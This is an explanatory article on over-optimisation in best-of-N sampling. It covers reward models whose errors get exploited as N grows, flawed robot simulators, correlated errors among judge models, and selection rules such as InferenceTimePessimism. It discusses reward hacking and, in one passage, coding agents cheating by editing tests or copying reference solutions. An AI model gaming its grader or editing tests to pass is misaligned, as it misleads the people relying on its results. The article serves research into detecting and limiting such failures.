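A design that takes less work starts from a fixed pool of answers that someone has already checked. Suppose a prompt has 32 answers, each with a score and a verdict of right or wrong. If best-of-N draws N of them at random, it returns the pool's top-scoring answer with probability N/32. Otherwise it returns the highest-scoring answer it drew. Averaging over all possible draws gives the expected accuracy for every N from 1 to 32 without generating new answers.

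The estimate rests on fewer answers as N grows. At N = 8, about 70% of winners are among the four highest-scoring answers. At N = 32 the only possible draw is the whole pool, so each prompt contributes a single answer, and the pool gives no information about larger N. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that a verifier's ROC curve determines the accuracy of best-of-N on a given problem. This curve plots the share of right answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, for every threshold. Accuracy at large N depends on the part of the curve where the threshold is so high that almost no answers pass, and a small pool has very few answers there.

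Gui and colleagues applied the method to PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. It has about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instructions with checkable requirements, and short Python programs. Thirteen learned reward models had scored the answers, which gives 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the average accuracy of all 32.

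In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top four answers were at least as accurate as the average. The other six were all on the Python task:

| Reward model | Pairs of programs ranked correctly | Accuracy of the top four, relative to average (points) | Best N | Accuracy lost between the best N and N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
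| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Four of the six reward models ranked pairs of programs less accurately than chance, so for those four, accuracy was highest with no selection. Most of these failures therefore came from poor graders rather than from strong selection on good ones. Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise and then fall in accuracy. An ordinary test of ranking accuracy on code would have revealed the problem in all six models, and Gui and colleagues found that such a test predicted failure about as well as their own measure of the top scores. Nemotron failed despite having 340 billion parameters.

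The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of it. They were less likely to contain examples or checks. A reward model that scores programs without running them could easily reward such features as if they were signs of correctness, but these comparisons do not prove that the features caused the high scores.

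The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. The four programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also improved accuracy for some base models and reduced it for others. A developer therefore cannot assume that an N reported as safe for one base model is safe for another.

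Gui and colleagues included a deliberately bad grader that favours long answers, to check that the method could detect failures outside code. The method detected this grader's failures on all five tasks. The absence of failures among the learned reward models in mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction-following is therefore informative, at least up to N = 32. But a program can check the answers in all five tasks, so these pools provide no evidence about qualities such as the tone, tact or honesty of a letter to a landlord.

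### A failure caused by the input format

Gui and colleagues also built larger pools of their own, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to generate 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (the MATH-500 set) and each of 1,319 school maths problems. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Only one of the 16 resulting curves fell by a statistically clear amount.

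The exception was Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 when it was given only the answer. Its best N dropped from 64 to 4, and by N = 256 the chosen answers had lost 6 points of accuracy. The missing question may explain this, but the format may also have contributed, because it presented the answer as a message from the user. The reward model normally receives a user's question followed by an assistant's reply.

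To separate the two changes, Gui and colleagues kept the normal format and altered only the question. In one version they replaced it with "[Question omitted]", and in another they paired each answer with the question from a different problem.

| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5, not significant |
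| Answer only, as a user's message | 58% | 4 | 6.0 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8) |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8, not significant |
| A different question and answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0, not significant |

Leaving out the question did little harm when the format stayed normal, so its absence alone cannot explain the fall. The change of format probably contributed, although the experiment does not show how. Length bias is an unlikely cause, because the highest-scoring answers in the failing condition were shorter than the rest and less likely to state a final answer in the required form. Results with another reward model, Skywork Qwen3-4B, were still improving at N = 256 in the same format.

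All four conditions used the same 256 answers to each problem, so the whole difference between them comes from the grader. If developers make a mistake in how they pass answers to a reward model, an otherwise useful grader can become harmful at large N.

### A robot with a flawed simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues deliberately created the grader's errors. They applied best-of-N to a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The robot works in a simulation, so they could calculate exactly what each movement would do.

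1. The model proposes N short sequences of movements.
2. A physics simulator predicts the result of each sequence over the next five control steps.
3. A program scores each prediction, with equal weight on safety and on progress towards the goal.
4. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score, and the process starts again.

Khattar and colleagues introduced errors only in the simulator used for scoring. One version added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The researchers ran 60 task cases ten times each, with N from 1 to 75. A run counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking any safety constraint, such as not touching a simulated human hand.

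| Verifier | Safe completion at N = 75 | Runs with a violation at N = 75 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Average of the three flawed simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Over all 60 cases, selection with a flawed simulator still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, about half of the gain from a perfect verifier. This gain of 3.2 points has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so there may be no real gain. The flaws did more damage to safety, where the robot got only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

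Some groups of tasks did get worse at large N. On the hardest tasks involving human safety, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues say they picked these groups after seeing the results. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so a 12-point gap could easily arise by chance, especially if it was found by looking through many groups. With 18 runs per case instead of ten, safe completion in the same group fell from 77% to 64%, which makes a real effect more likely. A second group had dropped from 34% to 14% between N = 30 and N = 50, but the pattern was weaker with more runs.

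In both of these groups, the predicted reward of the chosen movements also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so their drops are not over-optimisation in the strict sense. A group of easy obstacle-avoidance tasks with noisy object positions is a better example. In these tasks, the predicted reward rose between N = 30 and N = 75, while the reward from the exact simulator fell slightly and safe completions dropped from 16 of 50 runs to 10.

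In one task, placing a frying pan, the perfect verifier raised the rate of safe completion to 100%, while the noisy one left it near zero at every N. The model proposed movements good enough to complete the task, but the noisy verifier's scores led the robot to choose others. This too is a selected example, with ten runs for each value of N.

### Unsafe movements that look safe

A robot can choose an unsafe movement because the score for progress outweighs the penalty for a violation that the simulator correctly predicts. It can also choose one because the simulator wrongly predicts that the movement is safe.

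Khattar and colleagues applied a stricter rule to saved decisions that included all 75 candidates. The rule discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and chose the best of the rest. With noisy object positions, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 when the rule used the first 5 candidates to 161 when it used all 75. With more candidates, the rule more often chose an unsafe movement that was predicted to be safe, and no filter based on the same predictions can remove such choices.

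The comparison is cleaner than the results for whole runs because the situations and candidates are identical for every N. However, the count excludes decisions at which no candidate looked safe. There were 268 of these with 5 candidates and none with 75, so some of the extra unsafe choices with 75 candidates may come from difficult situations that are missing from the count for 5.

### Softer selection and new weights

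Khattar and colleagues tested two remedies at N = 75. The first selects a candidate by a random draw, with probability proportional to exp(β × score/σ), instead of always taking the top score. Here σ is the typical spread of scores within a set of candidates, and β, which is unrelated to the β in the fitted curve above, sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

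Moderate values of β helped with both kinds of faulty arm. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, β = 16 raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When it responded too strongly, β = 8 raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. With noisy object positions, the best setting gained only about a percentage point. No single value of β was best for both measures and all three errors, so a developer would need to know something about the simulator's faults to choose one.

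Both figures are higher than the 49.8% that strict selection achieved with the perfect simulator. The difference may be chance, but it may also arise because even the exact score is a proxy for safe completion. The "perfect" verifier predicts the next five steps exactly, but the movement that looks best over those steps need not be best for the whole task.

The second remedy changes the weights on safety and progress by fitting them to the exact rewards of saved candidates. On the human-safety group that had got worse, a lottery with the new weights produced 43 safe completions in 50 runs, compared with 34 with the original weights. The new weights did not bring the same benefit on other tasks. Over 57 cases not used in the fitting, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% when the arm responded too strongly, but fell from 54.2% to 48.8% when it responded too weakly. With noisy positions,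 the fitting procedure set the weight on safety to zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

### Why early work found a general fall and recent pools a rare one

In 2022 Gao and colleagues found that, in general, the true reward eventually fell. In 2026 Gui and colleagues found a clear rise and fall in only one of 65 combinations. Better reward models probably explain much of the difference. The largest proxy in the earlier study had 3 billion parameters, while 12 of the 13 reward models in PPE have at least 7 billion. On the 2022 curve, a modest improvement in the reward model moves the peak a long way. In the illustration above, cutting β by a third would move the best N from about 150 to about 22,000. A pool of 32 or 256 answers would then show only the rising part of the curve.

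Stronger verification can also sustain the gains. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) report in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* that a simple system, in which a model samples many answers and checks each one itself, kept improving as they scaled it up.

The experiments also measure different things. The gold model scores the whole answer, so it can give a lower score to a reply that has become bloated or odd. The pools record only whether an answer is correct, so a bloated but correct answer still gets full marks. The rarity of falls in these pools is therefore weak evidence about open-ended writing, which the 2022 experiment studied.

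Gui and colleagues are also cautious about calling a drop in accuracy a fall. Of their 16 curves for mathematics, 13 peaked before N = 256, but in 12 of those the later loss was at most 1.1 points and could have been noise, so these 12 are better described as plateaus. A developer who keeps sampling beyond such a peak loses little accuracy but generates many extra answers for no benefit.

The small N of most recent pools is only part of the explanation. Yano and colleagues used pools of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and base model, in mathematics and code. With one recent 8-billion-parameter reward model, average accuracy rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192. In about 71% of cases, right answers had the higher average score and wrong answers the larger spread. The Gaussian formula predicts an eventual fall under these conditions, but for many of these problems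 that fall must come after N = 8,192 or not at all.

The average rose despite large losses on some problems. On the subset where over-optimisation occurred, the same reward model's accuracy fell from 15.7% at N = 32 to 4.9% at N = 8,192, but gains on the other problems more than made up for this. These problems were chosen because accuracy fell on them, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate what would happen on a typical problem. Still, a developer who watches only the average can keep increasing N while the answers to some problems get worse.

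## Checking the winner with a second measure

A developer whose users ask for letters or web pages usually has no gold reward model, answer key or exact simulator. The developer can still score the chosen answer with a second measure, or check, that plays no part in the choice. If the reward keeps rising with N while the check stalls or falls, stronger selection may be favouring answers that the grader overrates. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the check is related to the reward.

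### Recording the two curves

For each of several hundred prompts, the developer draws a pool of answers, scores them all with the proxy reward and finds the winner at N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The developer then scores only the winners with the second measure. Averaging over prompts gives one curve for each measure. Both curves should start at N = 1 so that the developer can compare every later point with the unselected base model.

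The gap between the two curves means little unless they share a scale, so the useful comparison is how each curve changes with N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a grader that adds the same constant to every true reward. This grader picks the same winners as a perfect one, even though all its scores are wrong.

Khattar and colleagues scored each chosen robot movement with both the flawed simulator and the exact one, so the two scores are on the same scale. In the frying-pan task, the flawed simulator's score rose from 0.119 at N = 5 to 0.196 at N = 75, while the exact score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Nearly all of the predicted reward was already error at N = 5, and selecting from more candidates increased the error.

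### Reading a rise, a flat line or a fall

If the second measure's score rises with the reward, either selection has improved the answers or the two measures share a weakness, such as overrating long letters.

When the second measure stays flat, the result is harder to interpret. The reward may have risen without any real improvement, as in a production system that Wahi describes. A prompt change raised the share of explanations that passed a judge model's test from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly because the explanations used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. But the second measure can also stay flat because it doesn't measure what improved, or because it is too coarse. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had a model score generated images from 1 to 10. Several images tied for the top score on over 80% of prompts, and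 at least 20 tied on about 30%. The choice among tied images is random, so both measures can level off while the pool still contains better images.

Swapping the two measures helps separate these cases. The developer uses the check instead of the reward to choose the best answer from the same pool. If the check score now rises with N, the base model was producing answers that do better on the check, but selecting by reward missed them. If the score stays flat, the base model may not be producing better answers, or the check may be unable to tell the answers apart.

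A falling score on the second measure is the clearest warning of over-optimisation, but it does not always mean that over-optimisation has occurred. If the measure covers everything the user wants, a fall means that selection is making the output worse. If it covers only one quality, a larger gain in another may outweigh the fall. For example, a letter that threatens legal action scores lower for politeness but may get the boiler fixed sooner.

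One check can also miss a failure that another would reveal. When Khattar and colleagues' robot handed over a soda with noisy object positions, completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75, with no safety violations at either. When it placed a banana and the simulated arm responded too weakly, the robot finished every run, but the share of runs with a violation rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks because the effects were strong, and each figure comes from only ten runs.

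### Best-of-N on Sketch2Code

*Sketch2Code* (Li, Zhang and Yang, 2024) is a benchmark in which a model turns a hand-drawn wireframe into a web page. It contains 731 sketches of 484 real pages. A program compares the generated page with the real one, called the reference page, by the areas that different types of component, such as text blocks, images and buttons, cover on each.

For each type c, the program divides the area that the component covers in both pages by the area that it covers in at least one of them. This ratio is called intersection over union, or IoU. Layout similarity is the weighted average

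layout similarity = Σ w(c) · IoU(c)

where w(c) is type c's share of the total component area in the two pages. If text makes up 70% of the area and overlaps by 30%, and images make up the other 30% and overlap by 20%, layout similarity is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27%.

Text similarity is the IoU for text blocks alone, and image similarity is the IoU for images alone. Neither depends on the content of the text or images.

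In *Review, Refine, Repeat* (2025), Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues used best-of-N on this benchmark as a baseline for an iterative method. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote N pages for each sketch at temperature 0.6, and the researchers selected the page with the highest layout similarity. They also recorded that page's text and image similarity to check for over-optimisation.

| N | Layout similarity (the reward) | Text similarity | Image similarity |
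|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 21.45 | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 24.02 | 22.59 | 15.91 |
| 6 | 25.75 | 22.91 | 17.67 |

All three scores rise throughout, which Chakraborty and colleagues interpret as a sign that the reward was not being over-optimised. The figures are consistent with that interpretation but are weak evidence for it.

The main difficulty is that text and image similarity are ingredients of the reward. On any one page, layout similarity can rise only if at least one component overlaps better or if the weights shift towards components that already overlap well. Since text and images cover much of a typical page, selecting for layout will tend to raise both checks. (An appendix to *Review, Refine, Repeat* describes image similarity as a comparison of visual appearance by a separate model. But its results table lists the scores beside figures copied from the benchmark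 paper, which are area overlaps, so the same definition probably applies.)

The checks could still have revealed a problem, because one component of a score can fall while the total rises. Li and colleagues saw this when they gave GPT-4o mini the page's text along with the sketch. Layout similarity rose from 11.5 to 16.3 and text similarity from 13.5 to 20.8, but image similarity dropped from 2.4 to 0.7. Best-of-N produced no such trade-off up to N = 6.

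Gains did slow on one check, text similarity. From N = 4 to N = 6, layout gained 1.73 points and image similarity 1.76, but text similarity gained only 0.32. Up to N = 4, text had gained about 0.8 points for each point of layout, and at that rate it would have gained about 1.4. The shortfall may be noise, since the paper gives no error bars for these scores. If a winner's text similarity varied by 10 points from run to run, the difference between two independent averages over 484 pages would have a standard error of about 0.6, and the shortfall of 1.1 would be less than two standard errors. It could also be an early sign that selection was finding pages with well-placed images and ordinary text. Testing larger values of N would be needed to tell.

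Six draws are too few to test the top of the reward's ranking, because only about 6% of winners at N = 6 come from the top 1% of scores. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold reward model, over-optimisation typically appeared at far larger N.

All three scores also depend on the same reference page, so the experiment used something close to the benchmark's own answer key as its reward. A deployed system would have no reference page, so it would need a grader that sees only the sketch and the generated page. That grader could make mistakes that this experiment could not reveal.

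Chakraborty and colleagues defend layout similarity by citing its correlation of about 90% with human satisfaction. Li and colleagues calculated that correlation (r² = 0.87) across ten models, comparing each model's average score with the share of its pages that people found satisfactory. Best-of-N has the harder task of choosing between pages that one model wrote for one sketch. When people compared two generated versions of the same page, layout similarity matched their choice 69.2% of the time. People agreed with one another only 65.8% of the time, so the metric did about as well as could be expected. But Li and colleagues had told annotators to ignore wording, colour and style, so even the human judgements do not show whether the selected pages were good in those respects.

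The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. Best-of-6 with Gemini 1.5 Flash beat a single page from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on layout similarity, 25.75 to 22.26. On text similarity, which was not directly used to pick the best of the six, Claude led 25.33 to 22.91. Rawal and colleagues select with one score and report another because a selected answer has an advantage on the score used to select it.

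The results show one clear plateau, at temperature 0.1, where best-of-N stopped improving after two pages at a layout similarity of about 21.9. With the same reward and base model at temperature 0.6, the score was still rising at N = 6. The plateau came from the sampler, because at the lower temperature the model wrote pages too similar for selection to matter.

### Searching for images with one score and checking with others

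Image generation offers better tests, because researchers have several scores that measure different things. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, worked with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. With the sampler they used for most of their tests, the starting noise determines the image, so searching for a good image means searching for good noise. They compared three ways to search:

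- **Random search** is best-of-N applied to images made from independently drawn noises.
- **Zero-order search** starts from one noise and tries a few others at a fixed distance from it. The one whose image scores highest becomes the new starting point, and the search repeats.
- **Search over paths** works on half-finished images. It adds fresh noise to several of them, removes some of it, keeps the highest-scoring versions and continues until the images are finished.

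The two local methods use earlier scores to choose where to search next. Ma and colleagues designed them to reduce what they call verifier hacking, in which a search converges on the biases of its scorer. They had seen this when random search used an image classifier's confidence as its reward, and the chosen images became easier to recognise but less varied. A score computed on one image at a time cannot detect a loss of variety. Ma and colleagues detected it with FID, which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. The local methods partly relieved the problem.

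They then ran all three methods with the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev on 200 varied prompts. Each search had enough computation for about 96 complete images. The aesthetic score predicts how people would rate an image's appearance and ignores the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt. ImageReward is trained on broader human preferences. The ensemble ranks images by their average position on all three scores. As a neutral check, Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the chosen images from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality.

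| Score used to search | Method | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One image | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic | Random | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| Aesthetic | Zero-order | 6.33 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 85.9 |
| CLIPScore | Random | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| CLIPScore | Zero-order | 5.72 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 85.5 |
| ImageReward | Random | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
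| ImageReward | Zero-order | 5.79 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 86.2 |
| Ensemble | Random | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |
| Ensemble | Zero-order | 5.99 | 0.77 | 1.38 | 87.3 |

Searching for aesthetic quality lowered CLIPScore and vice versa, but the Gemini grade rose in both cases. This looks more like a trade-off between two narrow qualities than a loss of overall quality, if Gemini's grades can be trusted. Gemini is also a learned judge, and it may overrate the same stylised images as the aesthetic score does.

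Zero-order search improved every score used for selection less than random search did, and its Gemini grades were also lower. Search over paths gave similar results. When CLIPScore guided the search, the local methods lost less aesthetic quality than random search, but they did not produce better images overall for the same budget.

Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, found the same order with a budget of 12 images. Their reward was a model trained to tell infrared photographs from greyscale ones, and they used FID, where lower is better, as the check. Random search raised the reward from 0.12 to 0.60 and improved FID from 74.6 to 66.7. Zero-order search raised the reward to 0.42 and improved FID to 69.2. FID supports the reward here, although both rely on images from the same collection of street scenes.

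*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports how the checks change with N for Infinity-2B, a smaller model that builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine. Choosing among independent images by aesthetic score raised that score from 6.06 for one image to 6.92 at N = 54 and 7.19 at N = 390. CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.68 and then to 0.67. Most of the fall had occurred by N = 54, so a developer who began recording CLIPScore at that point would have seen it stay almost flat.

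### Swapping the scorer

Riise and colleagues also changed the scorer while keeping N at 195. They used 1,800 prompts that test whether an image has the right colours, textures, positions and numbers of objects. Programs that took no part in the selection then scored the winning images.

| Score used to choose | Colour | Texture | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
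| Aesthetic | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIPScore | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

With ImageReward as the scorer, the position score, which tests arrangements such as a giraffe to the right of a tree, barely moved after 195 draws. When LLaVA-OneVision, a larger model that can reason about images, selected the images instead, the score rose to 0.36. The base model had been producing better-arranged images, but ImageReward had failed to select them. The remedy for this plateau is a better scorer, since more draws with ImageReward would probably achieve little.

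Selecting images by aesthetic score made both texture and position worse than taking a single image. When Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on FLUX.1-dev, texture also fell, from 0.63 to 0.58, but position improved slightly, from 0.24 to 0.26. The harm to position may therefore be specific to one base model or due to chance.

These programs also overlap with at least one scorer. In Ma and colleagues' version of the test, the mark for complex scenes includes CLIPScore, so part of any gain on that mark is automatic when CLIPScore is used to choose the image.

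### When the check shares the reward's errors

A simple model shows how far a related check can mislead. Let R be the true reward, and let

S = R + E₁ and T = R + E₂

be the proxy reward and the check. R and the two errors follow bell curves with variance 1. The errors are independent of R but have correlation c with each other.

The reward's error varies as much as the true reward does, so, as before, only half of any gain in S is a gain in true reward on average. S has variance 2 and its covariance with the check, T, is 1 + c, so each extra point of S raises T by (1 + c)/2 points on average. If the errors are unrelated (c = 0), the check rises as much as the true reward, by 0.5 points. At c = 0.8, the check rises by 0.9 points, while the true reward still rises by only 0.5.

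At N = 64, the winner's proxy reward is about 3.3 points above average, and the apparent gain depends on c:

| Correlation between the errors | Gain on the check | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.07 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.42 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The values 0.07 and 0.42 come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested judge models on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini judges. Between a leading judge and an open-weight one, the correlation was 0.07. Using models from different companies for the reward and the check may therefore do little to make them independent. These figures describe right-or-wrong verdicts on ordinary pairs, so they are only a rough guide to c among the highest-scoring answers.

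In this model the check exaggerates a real gain, and it can also rise when the true reward falls. Suppose that, near the top of the ranking, R falls by 0.3 points for each extra point of S. The error in S has then grown by 1.3 points. If the check's error grows by c times as much, the check changes by −0.3 + 1.3c. With independent errors it falls by 0.3, the same as R. At c = 0.42 it rises by about 0.25, so the developer sees two rising curves while the answers get worse. Any correlation above about 0.23 hides this fall.

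Adding more checks of the same kind does not help. If ten judges' errors each have correlation c with the reward's error, the judges' average score still rises by (1 + c)/2 for each point of S. The average is less noisy than a single judge's score, so the developer becomes more confident in the same exaggerated figure.

Agreement among the judges can't reveal the problem either. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot identify an error that all judges share. The scores would be the same if an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by that amount. For example, if all the judges give a long letter two extra points, their scores are the same as if the letter really were two points better. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise finds that checks based on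 agreement fail when models share a consistent error, because the models don't contradict each other.

Shared errors are especially likely when a judge resembles the base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company as the judge, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it gave the same wrong answer itself.

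### Choosing and using a check

A good check gets its information in a different way from the reward. If a judge model chooses a program, running the program is a better check than asking another judge. Afrin and Shihab recommend pairing an exact verifier with a held-out judge rather than using two closely related language models. Even an exact check may share part of the reward. For example, Khattar and colleagues' exact simulator used the same five-step scoring rule as their flawed simulators.

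The developer must also not use the check to make any decision that the check will later evaluate, including when to stop. Suppose true quality is the same at six values of N, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points. If the developer picks the N with the highest score and reports that score, it will be about 2.5 points too high on average, because picking the highest score favours upward errors. Gui and colleagues avoided this by using half of their labelled data to set the limit on N and the other half to measure whether the limit helped.

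When a check takes too many resources to run on every answer, it should be run on the answers that selection returns, since a random sample contains few of the top-scoring ones. For coding agents, *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) used a judge to check all 2,300 attempts that had passed their tests for cheating, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. The judge flagged 17, and no best-of-N setting differed significantly from its baseline. This is good evidence against an increase in those kinds of cheating, but a judge with a fixed list of cheating methods can miss new ones.

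For open-ended writing, the most direct check is to show people the winning answers from a small N and a large N, in random order and without their scores, and ask which they prefer. Small differences take many comparisons to detect. If people truly prefer the large-N answer 55% of the time, a developer needs nearly 800 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

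## Selection rules that trust the top score less

When quality falls at large N, a developer can draw fewer answers, or draw just as many and choose less greedily among the high scorers. It helps to first know how well any rule could do with the same base model and grader.

### A limit on every selection rule

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers a selection rule returns with those of a hypothetical better model, the target. A rule's *regret* is the target's average true reward minus the average true reward of the rule's answers. Two quantities limit how small the regret can be.

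The first is *coverage*, which describes how readily the base model produces the target's answers:

C = average, over the target's answers, of (target's probability of the answer) / (base model's probability of the answer)

Suppose the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, and the target writes only those correct answers, in the same proportions relative to each other. The target is then 20 times as likely as the base model to write each correct answer, so C = 20. A larger C means worse coverage.

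The second is the grader's mean squared error, ε², which is the average of (proxy reward − true reward)² over the base model's answers.

Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below

¼ · √(C·ε²)

however many answers it draws. For any rule, some problem with this coverage and this error makes the regret at least that large (the proof needs C to be 16 or more). With C = 20 and ε² = 0.01, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the limit is about 0.11. The difficulty is that ε² is an average over everything the base model writes, and the errors may be concentrated where they matter most. If they all fall on the 5% of answers that are correct, the squared error there is 0.2 and the typical error is 0.45, although the typical error over all answers is only 0.1.

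For best-of-N, they prove that once N is larger than about C·log(R/ε²), the regret is at most a constant times

R·C·log(R/ε²)/N + √(N·ε²)

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer as good as the target's. The second term grows, because best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by up to N, so the squared error among the chosen answers can be up to N times the average. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which the regret really does grow in this way, apart from logarithmic factors.

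Even at the best N, best-of-N can fall short of the limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its guaranteed regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the typical error, while the limit shrinks in proportion to ε. If the typical error falls to an eighth of its value, so does the limit, but the best-of-N guarantee falls only to a quarter.

This gap closes when no answer's ratio under the target is much higher than the average ratio C. In the example above, every correct answer has the same ratio of 20, so a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly as good as any rule can be. The theory therefore gives little reason to abandon best-of-N for problems with right and wrong answers. Its warning applies when quality is graded, because the best answers may then be far rarer than the merely good ones.

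### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-N, a single number controls both how widely the developer searches and how strongly the choice depends on the score. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a rule that they call InferenceTimePessimism, which has an extra setting β:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) over the N answers equals β.
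3. Go through the answers one at a time. Accept an answer with probability (score − λ)/(R − λ), and reject it if its score is below λ.
4. Return the first accepted answer.

If the rule accepts nothing, the theoretical version returns one more random draw, and the version in their main experiment falls back on best-of-N.

If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. The rule accepts an answer that scores 0.9 half of the time and an answer that scores 1 every time. This makes the top-scoring answers about 10 times as likely as they were in the base model, however large N is. By comparison, best-of-N with 8,192 draws can multiply an answer's probability by 8,192.

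The rule approximately maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the change in an answer's probability. A penalty on KL divergence would instead give weights proportional to e^(score/β). These weights can become so large that sampling with them takes exponentially many draws, and no choice of β guarantees the best possible regret under the KL penalty.

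With β = √(ε²/C), InferenceTimePessimism is guaranteed regret within a constant factor of the limit for every sufficiently large N. Accuracy can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level. A developer can't calculate C or ε² without knowing the true reward, so choosing β in practice requires some labelled answers.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems used in several experiments above. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking a single answer from the base model, Phi-3-Mini.

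| Reward model | Best-of-N, N = 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism, best β |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Each figure is uncertain by about one point. The comparison favours the new rule because it uses the best β for that rule but a fixed, very large N for best-of-N. With OASST, best-of-N accuracy rose at first and then fell as N grew, so a smaller N would have done better. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did about as well as the new rule even at 8,192 draws. The results support using the new rule to protect against a badly chosen N, but they don't show that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

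### The case for ordinary best-of-N

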